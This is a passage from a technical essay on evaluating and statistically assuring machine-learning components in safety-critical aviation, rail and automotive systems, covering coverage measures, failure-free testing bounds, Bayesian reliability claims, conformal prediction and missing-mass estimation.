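The altitude data fill almost nine tenths of the bins but fail on divergence, because most of them lie within 500 feet of the intruder while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues chose that target from expert judgement and concede that it may be too broad, so the problem may be the target rather than the data. The excellent scores for time also call for caution, because a simulator that records each encounter at regular intervals produces a nearly uniform distribution of times by itself. They chose a uniform target for time for the same reason.

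The published values of V do not fit the paper's formula. For time in VCAS, a V of 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, the test rejects a parameter only when χ² exceeds about 123, yet it rejected this one. The calculation probably also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, which would roughly reconcile several of the figures. If so, the paper's formula would give a V of about 0.21 for range in HCAS, which is moderate instead of excellent, and altitude in VCAS would fail on both measures.

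Both measures are also computed for one parameter at a time. For example, half the runway images in operation might be taken at night and half in rain. A set of 10,000 images showing 4,999 dry nights, 4,999 rainy days, one rainy night and one dry day would match both distributions exactly and cover every pair of values. But only one image would show a rainy night, whereas in operation one in four might.

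Other researchers have not found a conclusive measure of coverage. The *MLEAP Final Report*, written for EASA in 2024 by a consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the methods the consortium tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all required careful expert analysis.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. Suppose the runway detector's ODD has 1,000 combinations, ten of which make up 99% of operation. A representative set of 10,000 images has about 100 from the other 990 combinations, so at least 890 combinations have no images. If the team adds ten images for each of the 990, rare conditions make up about half of the set. A detector that is right on 99.9% of common images and 90% of rare ones will be right 99.8% of the time in operation but score about 95%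 on the enlarged set.

Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first and completeness second, and return to the start whenever they add data. With rare enough conditions, this loop ends only when the representative data alone are numerous enough to fill every bin. It is more practical to keep two test sets, one to estimate performance in operation and one to look for weak spots. The team could instead weight the results for each combination by how often it occurs, but for rare combinations that frequency is usually a guess. (Situations that nobody has yet observed have a total probability of their own, the missing mass, which needs a different kind of estimate.)

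### Scenarios on the road

A table of parameters describes conditions at a single moment, but many dangers on the road depend on how a situation develops. Engineers therefore sort driving into scenario categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and add tags for details, such as a vehicle on the left that blocks an escape. de Gelder and colleagues distinguish two types of coverage.

Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD. For each tag in each category, the team counts the recorded scenarios, N, and compares this with a required number, n:

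*coverage = sum of min(n, N) / (n × number of tag–category pairs)*

With n = 10, a pair with four recorded scenarios counts as 0.4 and a pair with 4,000 counts as 1, so having many common scenarios can't make up for a lack of rare ones.

Conversely, Type II coverage measures whether the categories cover the driving data. One version is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Others count how many vehicles near the automated one take part in a scenario.

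de Gelder and colleagues tried both types on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Type I coverage was 100% for 18 tags, with at least ten scenarios for every tag in every category. These tags describe the types, positions and movements of vehicles. None of them concerns weather or light, so the figure would be the same if every recording came from a sunny afternoon.

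Type II coverage was only about 75%. In the remaining moments, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that matched the ten categories. These moments are the closest equivalent so far to an unexplained branch in conventional code. The recorded traffic is independent of the list of categories, so a mismatch between the two can reveal a category that the engineers forgot. This works only for conditions that the recordings contain, and drone recordings of vehicle positions don't capture dirty lenses or glare.

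The gap is also easy to close without learning much. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised the coverage of moments to 100%. That category is reasonable, but a catch-all category such as "anything else" would also have raised coverage to 100%.

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, adapted Type I coverage to a driving system's training data. They searched about 250,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following a vehicle, and counted how often each set of patterns occurred. Because complex scenes need more training examples, they multiplied coverage by one minus a complexity score. A scene with half the required examples and a complexity of 0.2 therefore scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. They report that the resulting score correlates with the performance of a trained route planner. This is more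 support than most coverage measures have, but having trained on similar scenes is still not evidence that the planner handles a scene safely.

### Missing parameters, labels and wide bins

All these percentages depend on the list the team starts with. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a network to mark the track in images taken from trains and trams. Their data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score, which measures how well the areas it marks overlap with the correct ones, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Fog was missing from the list as well as from the data, so its absence did not lower the pairwise coverage.

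In the same study, a stop-sign recognition network missed 3.33% of signs in the original images and 32.6% when artificial snow was added. Snow was another condition without a label. In both cases Sahu and Carlan found the missing condition by thinking about the weather, and the coverage figure did not indicate that it was missing.

A single label can also cover conditions that differ in important ways. "Rain" includes drizzle on a clean lens and a downpour with spray from other aircraft, and "night" includes airports with and without bright buildings behind the runway. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

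In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl avoid labels by training a separate network to summarise each image in a few numbers. They divide the range of each number into sections and count the combinations of sections that the tests reach. For example, two numbers with ten sections each give 100 combinations. A second part of the network can turn a combination that no test reached back into an image, so an engineer can see roughly what is missing. In their experiments, the method produced better-balanced test sets than neuron coverage did, but its success at revealing failures varied greatly with the data, the network and the settings. Because the sections come from existing images, a type of weather that none of those images shows has no section of its own.

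Wide bins raise coverage with few tests. With two bins for each variable, VerticalCAS has 32 full combinations, so 32 tests would cover them all. But each altitude bin would span 1,500 feet and each time bin 30 seconds, and the right advisory could change many times within one bin. The altitude bins of Stefani and colleagues are 30 feet wide, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, which at least gives an assessor a physical reason to examine. The team should choose bin widths before it sees the coverage figure. EASA gives the same advice about representativeness methods, to avoid justifying them after the fact.

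### Filling bins with simulated tests

Photographing a runway in every rare combination of conditions could take years, so teams simulate many of these combinations. EASA prefers real-world test data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing model, because a high-fidelity version of that model can supply all the test data.

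How far an assessor should trust a simulated test depends on the component's inputs. VerticalCAS receives a few numbers, and a simulated altitude of 400 feet is the same input as a measured one. The simulator still has to model how quickly an aircraft responds to an advisory, but engineers can check that against flight data. The runway detector receives every pixel of an image, including any errors in how the simulator renders wet tarmac. It may fail on a simulated image because of an artefact that no camera produces, or succeed because the simulated runway is too clean.

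The railway experiment has this problem, because some of the fall in the score may come from how the fog was added rather than from the fog itself. Adding random noise to the images brought the score below 5%, so the network was sensitive to artificial changes. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected data. A team could test this by photographing a track in real fog, adding artificial fog to clear images of the same track, and comparing the network's errors on the two sets. Matching average scores would not be enough, because the network might still fail in different places.

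Such a comparison supports the simulator only for conditions similar to those compared. This is a problem because teams most need simulation where real data are scarce or dangerous to collect. A simulated image of heavy fog at night can fill an empty bin in the table even if nobody has checked the simulator beyond light fog by day. The table should therefore record which bins contain only simulated tests, and how close the conditions in each are to the nearest ones where the simulator was compared with real data.

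### One test in a bin

Even with well-chosen bins and real data, one passing test says little about the rest of its bin. Sahu and Carlan point out that a single data point is enough to satisfy their coverage measure for a combination. Stefani and colleagues explain the weakness with a model that Jeffrey Voas developed for conventional software. For a test to reveal a fault, three things have to happen:

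- **Execution:** the test runs the faulty part of the program.
- **Infection:** the fault makes the program's internal state wrong.
- **Propagation:** the wrong state changes an output that someone can observe.

The satellite's solar-paddle fault passed the first two stages and stopped at the third, because the wrong inertia matrix made no visible difference in the functional tests.

A learned component has no single faulty line of code, but the model still applies fairly well. A test that falls in a bin exercises that region of the ODD but may not trigger a failure there. If the runway detector fails on 2% of the images in a bin, it would take 114 independent, randomly chosen images from that bin to have a 90% chance of triggering the failure at least once.

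The test also has to reveal the failure. If the detector misses the runway in one frame and conventional software fills it in from the previous frame, a test that checks only the aircraft's path will pass. If half of the failures are hidden this way, the chance that one image reveals the problem falls from 2% to 1%. Recording the detector's own output as well as the aircraft's path would restore the chance to 2%. Stefani and colleagues suggest that future work plant faults deliberately to show whether the tests in a bin can expose an error there.

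## What a finite number of tests can show

A team can also draw test inputs at random from the operational profile instead of using bins, and calculate how often the component could still fail if every test passed. The calculation is short and requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

### The rule of three

Suppose the runway detector fails on a random input with unknown probability p, and the team runs n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean run unlikely, so the team looks for the value at which the chance falls to 5%:

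*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

*p ≈ 3/n*

After n tests with no failures, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

A team therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure to claim less than one failure per thousand demands. If one test fails, the team needs about 4,740 tests in total to make the same claim. The numbers are the same for a ten-line program and a network with a billion weights, which is much of the method's appeal.

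A good component can fail this test. A detector that fails once in 10,000 inputs is ten times better than this claim requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. A team that can't accept that risk should plan a longer test that allows a few failures, and should set the number allowed before testing starts.

Testing is practical when the target is one failure in a thousand. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which by the same rule would require three billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 342 years.

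### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target is less extreme than it sounds. If each of 1,000 aircraft has a system that just meets the target, the fleet still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways around the problem. Their example is a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected time to the first failure is 114 years.

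Another approach is to find faults, fix them, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment. For one of them, the trend would reach the target after engineers removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

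Testing faster than real time works better, at least on paper. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure depends on how often the system receives an input in use:

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |

Butler and Finelli considered the last rows of little use for flight control, which needs ten or more inputs a second. For a learned component that acts only occasionally, computing time may no longer be the obstacle. Many computers can run a network in parallel, but somebody still has to supply hundreds of millions of independent, realistic inputs and know the right answer to each. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that for conventional software, too,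 inexpensive simulation had made very long tests feasible, and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the source of expected answers could be trusted.

Littlewood and Strigini's original paper also has a simple result for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

so the chance of lasting as long again is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a further billion hours has to watch a billion hours first.

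For cars the targets are looser, but the distances are still enormous. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. This is the figure that Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made well known. With 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, it takes about 12.5 years. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety before release. (Large commercial fleets can accumulate such mileage, but only after release.)

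Standards have long allowed for this limitation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating systems at its most critical level, and acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Adding what the assessor knew before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything already known about the car, but a real manufacturer has spent years designing, analysing and simulating it. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. However, nobody can justify a complete prior, and when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

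Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to driverless cars, the assessor states three things:

- an engineering goal, ε, for the failure rate
- a confidence, θ, that the design has already met this goal
- a floor below which no failure rate could be, because tyres burst and engines fail whatever the software does

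Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that leaves the assessor with the *least* confidence in the claim after the tests. If there have been no failures, this worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and all the rest on a rate just too high for the claimed bound p. The odds that the claim is true are then

*θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))*

after n failure-free miles. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human fatality rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident in the design starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the miles only have to double the odds. This takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million.

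So a strong prior cuts Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to a quarter. The comparison is a little loose, because their 95% describes the test procedure, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief. The assessor was already 90% confident before the first mile, and 69 million miles of driving raised that to 95%. However long the failure-free test runs, the method never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

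Once a fleet has caused deaths, the floor on the death rate becomes one of the most important inputs, though it hardly matters when there have been none. For a claim that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues suppose that it has caused 43 deaths, about the number expected at that rate over Kalra and Paddock's five billion miles. Conservative Bayesian inference then requires 79 billion miles, largely because they set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. Under the worst prior, a car that met its goal would have a death rate at the floor, and 43 deaths would be almost impossible with such a car. With a floor of 10⁻¹², their formula gives about 45 billion miles.

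Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying 90% prior confidence by asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that all n earlier projects succeeded should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight comparable projects, all successful. Success here means being a hundred times safer than human drivers, and confirming it would take billions of miles per project. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect the confidence to come mainly from simple conventional subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by established methods. The prior would then mostly concern the parts that were not learned. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers who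 had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, still describes strong claims as hard to prove and heavily dependent on prior confidence.

Assumptions meant to be conservative can still lead to optimistic claims. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, is not the worst for another, such as the expected failure rate, and that confusing them leads to optimistic errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with test records. They consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Its log may record only that it failed, not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. Even when an assessor tries to use such records conservatively, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic.

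### Combining robustness with an operational profile

Evidence about the network itself could also feed into the estimate. Robustness checks around known images produce a great many local results, which are hard to add up because some of the images represent common situations and others rare ones. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, weight each local result by how often inputs fall near it:

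*failure probability = sum over cells of (probability of an input in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong)*

One method divides the input space into cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. It estimates the probability of each cell by smoothing the recorded data, and the network's error rate in each cell by running the network on random points there. It then multiplies the two estimates for each cell, adds up the products, and attaches a margin of error to the total.

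They first tried this on artificial data with two inputs, where they could examine every cell. The table compares their estimates with ordinary test errors.

| Data | Cells | Error on test data | Average error over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

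In the running example, the weighting raises the estimate, as it should, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the network tends to make its mistakes. But the test error is nearly four times as high as the weighted estimate. This is a concern if the test data follow the operational profile, because the test error is then a direct estimate of the same failure probability.

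Dong and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the network is robust, but the averages seem at least as likely to result from how the method handles empty cells. When a cell contains no recorded data, they treat the majority vote of the network's own outputs as the right answer. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. This would also explain why the gap is largest, almost tenfold, for the sparse data, where more cells should be empty.

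The margins of error are doubtful too. For the running example, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would make the bound about 0.88%. The published figure fits only if the reported "variance" is a standard deviation or the calculation left out the square root.

Images have far too many cells to examine every one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those numbers, and check a random sample of cells around recorded images. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. In both cases they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered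 images. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability. On the wheeled robot, it cut average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the robot less reliable even though it is more robust.

That result is useful because a robustness score alone would have favoured the worse network. The estimate is weaker as a figure for an assurance case because it rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the recorded data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption may not hold, since developers usually collect balanced training data so that the network learns rare classes as well as common ones.

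### Ten frames of the same runway

All the calculations so far count tests or miles, and the choice of what to count can matter more than the number. Suppose the runway detector misses 1% of frames, and the aircraft is in danger only if the detector misses ten in a row. The probability of missing any given ten consecutive frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the errors are independent, but 10⁻² if whatever causes a miss affects all ten, so the error rate per frame isn't enough to determine the risk.

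Reality is usually somewhere in between, but it can be surprisingly close to the bad end. Say that 1% of approaches are foggy, that the detector misses 90% of frames in fog, and that it misses about 0.1% otherwise. The total is still 1%, and within each kind of weather the errors can be completely independent:

| | Independent errors | Fog on 1% of approaches | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
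| At least one of ten frames missed | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1% |
| All ten frames missed | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.35% | 1% |

Dependence between frame errors lowers the values in the first row and raises those in the second. Assuming independence is therefore cautious if a single wrong frame can cause harm, but it can underestimate the probability of failure by many orders of magnitude if the system relies on later frames to correct earlier ones.

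Littlewood and Strigini describe the same mechanism in programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams had no contact. Adding a second channel therefore improves a system less than multiplying the two programs' failure rates would suggest.

Dependence between tests also weakens the 3/n bound. Three thousand passing frames support a failure probability below 0.1% only if the frames are independent. If they come from 30 approaches and errors are fully shared within each one, the team effectively has 30 tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%. That bound is per approach rather than per frame, which is probably more useful to a pilot.

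Assessors who doubt that tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference with a separate probability that one failure follows another. The assessor states how confident they are that successive runs are positively or negatively dependent. Salako and Muhammad, who treat each decision of their monitor as one test, say that independence is "only approximate, at best" and recommend checking how much the conclusion changes without assuming it.

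### Bounds on performance with unseen data

In LM-04, EASA asks for bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. Such a bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than some number".

The classical way to get this number uses the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs for which some setting of the weights can reproduce every possible assignment of two labels. A family of networks with a high VC dimension could fit almost anything, including noise, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that the network learned something real. One bound in EASA's paper, for VC dimension d and n training examples, is

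*gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )*

With d = 100,000, a million training images and δ = 0.01:

- d × ln(2n/d) = 100,000 × ln 20 ≈ 299,573
- ln(1/δ) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6
- gap < √(299,578 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.55

If the detector is wrong on 1% of its training images, the bound guarantees only that it will be wrong on less than 56% in operation, and a coin toss would be wrong on only 50%. Reducing the gap between the training and operational error rates to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images. Large image networks usually have a VC dimension well above 100,000, so the bound is even looser for them. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, though it hopes for tighter ones.

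Meanwhile it accepts bounds from a separate test set. A standard one, Hoeffding's inequality, is

*gap < √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )*

where n is now the number of test images and the gap is the difference between test error and expected error. With only 10,000 images and the same δ, it gives 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The complexity of the network has disappeared from the formula. Training picks one network out of a vast family because it does well on the training images, so a bound based on those images has to allow for every network that training might have picked. The test images played no part in the choice, so the bound has to cover only one.

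Under a later objective, LM-14, applicants are asked to verify the LM-04 bounds using the test set. This is a real check if the bound came from the training data, but if it came from the test set, the applicant would need a second set, because reusing the same images adds nothing. Both kinds of bound assume that operational inputs follow the same distribution as the data, and neither can be used to detect when they don't.

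### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction gives each output an error margin, which a pilot can use to judge how far to trust that output. A bound on the average error doesn't provide this. Suppose a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line. The team records the size of the network's error on each of 999 labelled images that it did not use for training, then sorts the errors. If the 950th smallest is 4 metres, the system reports every later estimate with a margin of plus or minus 4 metres.

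If the next image comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds for any network and any distribution of inputs. For a classifier, the same procedure produces a set of labels. The hit rate is called prediction-set coverage, which is unrelated to test coverage.

A detector that always answers "runway or no runway" is right 100% of the time but useless, so the size of the prediction sets matters as much as how often they contain the correct answer. The 95% hit rate is an average over possible sets of calibration images. With one particular set of 999 images, the true rate will usually be between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

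The more serious limitation is that the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it applies to all inputs taken together. If a tenth of landings are at night, the margin could contain the true distance in 99% of cases by day and 59% at night:

*0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95*

Calibrating day and night separately fixes this if the team has enough labelled images of each. The team can do the same for rain, particular airports, or any other condition it can name and recognise. Without further assumptions, though, no finite calibration set can guarantee a 95% hit rate at every individual input with margins narrow enough to use.

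Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. If the airline moves the aircraft to a schedule on which half the landings are at night, the hit rate in this example falls from 95% to 79%, even though the network is unchanged. One of the two main repairs researchers have developed since 2019 is weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration images of conditions that have become more common. This restores the guarantee if the team knows how the frequencies changed and the relation between images and distances stayed the same. It can't help with a condition that has no calibration images, because there are none to reweight.

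Adaptive methods need no knowledge of the shift. The system widens its margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit, which keeps the long-run hit rate close to 95% whatever happens. This requires the system to receive the true distance soon after each estimate. Even with that long-run rate, the system may miss on every frame of one foggy approach and make up for it with more hits over the following week.

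### How valid tests lose their value

Most failures of statistical evidence in practice occur because a team runs a sound test and then does something, often quite reasonable, that invalidates it, rather than because of a problem with the formulas.

Repeated attempts are the most common example. A network with a failure probability of exactly one in a thousand, just too high for the claim, has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests. If the team builds 20 such networks and tests each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To correct for this, the team can plan for 20 attempts from the start and allow each a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which only doubles the number of tests per attempt, from about 3,000 to about 6,000. The team can use the same images every time, as long as someone else keeps them and tells the developers only "pass" or "fail". The correction no longer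 holds once developers look at the failed images and adjust the network to them, because the network has then partly learned the test.

Test images can also leak into training unnoticed. EASA asks that the test set of a safety-related application share no data points with the training data. Consecutive frames from one landing are different data points, so a random split of the frames would meet this condition and still test the network on near copies of its training images. Splitting by flight or by airport avoids this.

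Retraining creates a new network, so test results from the old one do not automatically apply to it. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence a manufacturer can reuse. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles from their earlier example. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than A needed, because the assessor has strong confidence in A's design but can judge B only by this comparison. Even without retraining, converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer can change some outputs, for instance by rounding its weights, so the converted network needs its own test run.

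Wrong labels matter more as the claims get stricter. If 0.5% of labels are wrong, a test of 2,995 images contains about 15 wrong labels, and a perfect detector will appear to fail on each of them. The engineers will look at those images and correct the labels, which improves the score. They have no reason to look at images where the detector agreed with a wrong label, so they won't make the corrections that would lower the score. There may be quite a few of these images if the same contractor labelled the training images.

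For some systems, the right answer in a test is not obvious. If Salako and Muhammad's monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account for uncertainty in the resulting labels.

Finally, the operational profile goes out of date. A team can sometimes adjust the bound without new tests. If no situation has become more than five times as common as it was in the test profile, the failure probability can be at most five times as high, so the bound of 3/n becomes 15/n. But no multiple of 3/n covers situations that had no chance of appearing in the tests.

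## Estimating what has not yet been seen

Coverage measures miss any situation that nobody put on the list, such as fog in the railway experiment. A team cannot test for a situation it hasn't thought of, but it can sometimes estimate how often such situations will occur. Their total probability is called the missing mass, and they include the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448.

### Counting the types that occur once

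Suppose the runway detector's team records 4,000 independent approaches and sorts them by type, such as "night, wet runway, low cloud". Twelve of the types occur exactly once. If the team shuffles the records, the last one differs in type from the 3,999 before it only if it is one of those twelve single occurrences, which has a probability of 12/4,000, or 0.3%. The next approach the team records will follow 4,000 others instead of 3,999, which makes little difference, so the chance that its type is new is also about 0.3%.

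This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher:

*missing mass ≈ f₁ / n*

Here f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once and n is the number of observations. The team doesn't have to guess how many types exist. (On average the estimate is very slightly too high, by at most 1/n, because the last record has only 3,999 others before it.)

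The margin of error is much larger than 0.3%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a theorem that holds for any distribution: the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most

*e^(−ε²n)*

With 4,000 approaches and 95% confidence, ε is 2.7 percentage points. The number of types that occur once also varies by chance. McDiarmid's inequality, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses for a similar bound, can account for this variation, and the two together give an upper limit of about 7.6%. The team would need about 2.4 million approaches to reduce the combined margin to 0.3 points this way.

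The team can get a tight limit with less effort by freezing its list of types, recording another 4,000 approaches, and counting how many don't fit. The missing mass can then be estimated as an ordinary proportion. If 12 approaches fall outside the list, it is below about 0.49% with 95% confidence. Braat and colleagues already have the label this requires, since they mark a driving scene as "unknown" when it matches none of their nine patterns.

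Missing mass isn't a failure rate, because the detector may work correctly on a type that nobody has recorded. If it fails on one in five approaches of unrecorded types, a missing mass of 0.3% adds 0.06 percentage points to its failure probability. The team can also restrict the count to types that matter, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* does with "interesting" items. If two of the twelve types are hazardous, the estimate for unseen hazardous types is 2/4,000, or 0.05%.

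The estimate does not show how many types are missing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the existing results apply only to the total probability of the missing types. A missing mass of 0.3% could be thirty types that each occur once in 10,000 approaches, or three thousand that each occur once in a million.

### The same data with finer types

If the team calls every approach "a landing", it has one type and a missing mass of zero. If it records the exact position of every cloud, each approach is its own type and the estimate is 100%. Both results are correct for their definitions. Splitting types can raise the true missing mass but never lower it, and merging them has the opposite effect.

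Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured a related effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than τ records, which is the missing mass when τ = 1. One of their data sets has 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gives 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gives 78. Blind-spot mass rose as the number of states increased, although the recordings were the same.

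Their main result is that blind-spot mass reached about 95% at τ = 5 in two unrelated domains, motion sensing and hospital admissions. This is weaker evidence of a general property of machine learning in use than they take it to be, because they chose how finely to divide the motion data. If the motion recordings were sorted by activity alone, none of the five activities they list would be a blind spot at τ = 5, since each has at least 122 recordings.

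The figures also don't measure anything unseen. Pal and colleagues present the method as Good-Turing estimation, but they calculated their results by setting each state's probability to its share of the records, so a state with no records has probability zero. The 95% for hospitals means about 261 of 275 admissions had a diagnosis code with fewer than five records. That is a useful warning about thin data, but at τ = 1 the same calculation would always give zero.

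### Collecting every driving scenario

In 2019 Hauer and colleagues approached the question "did we test all scenarios?" as a coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of every coupon. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, explain and reuse the method:

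1. Estimate the probability of each known scenario category from the data.
2. Add an imaginary new category with a small probability, p_new, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws until every category has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that is enough in 95% of the simulations.

A data set of that size counts as complete for categories more common than p_new. The table compares the results with the number of draws that gives a 95% chance of seeing the new category, a much simpler calculation that doesn't involve the other categories.

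| Categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, artificial data (Hauer) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 45, artificial data (Hauer) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 64, motorway data | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128, motorway data | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253, motorway data | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| New category alone | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

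Most of the simulated figures are close to the last row, which is the 3/n bound in another form. The exceptions are in the rows for 128 and 253 categories. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that more categories require more data, contrary to Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of categories made no difference.

The two findings are probably compatible. With 128 categories, some known ones are rarer than 0.001, so most of the simulation's draws go to finding those again. A category with one record among the 9,841 training scenarios would raise the requirement to about 29,500, but the team has already seen that category and doesn't need to find it twice. The effect disappears when p_new is smaller than the probability of every known category, as Roßberg and colleagues recommend.

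By this criterion, with p_new at 0.001, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough for 64 categories but only about a third of what 128 categories require. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a strong incentive to choose as few categories as possible, and that there is no reliable measure yet for choosing the right number.

Using their categories as evidence of completeness has two further problems. A neural network assigns every scenario, however bizarre, to the nearest entry in a catalogue of fixed size, so no scenario ever counts as new. They also balanced the data to contain similar numbers of vehicles changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in lane. Real motorway traffic doesn't have those proportions, so the category probabilities don't describe it.

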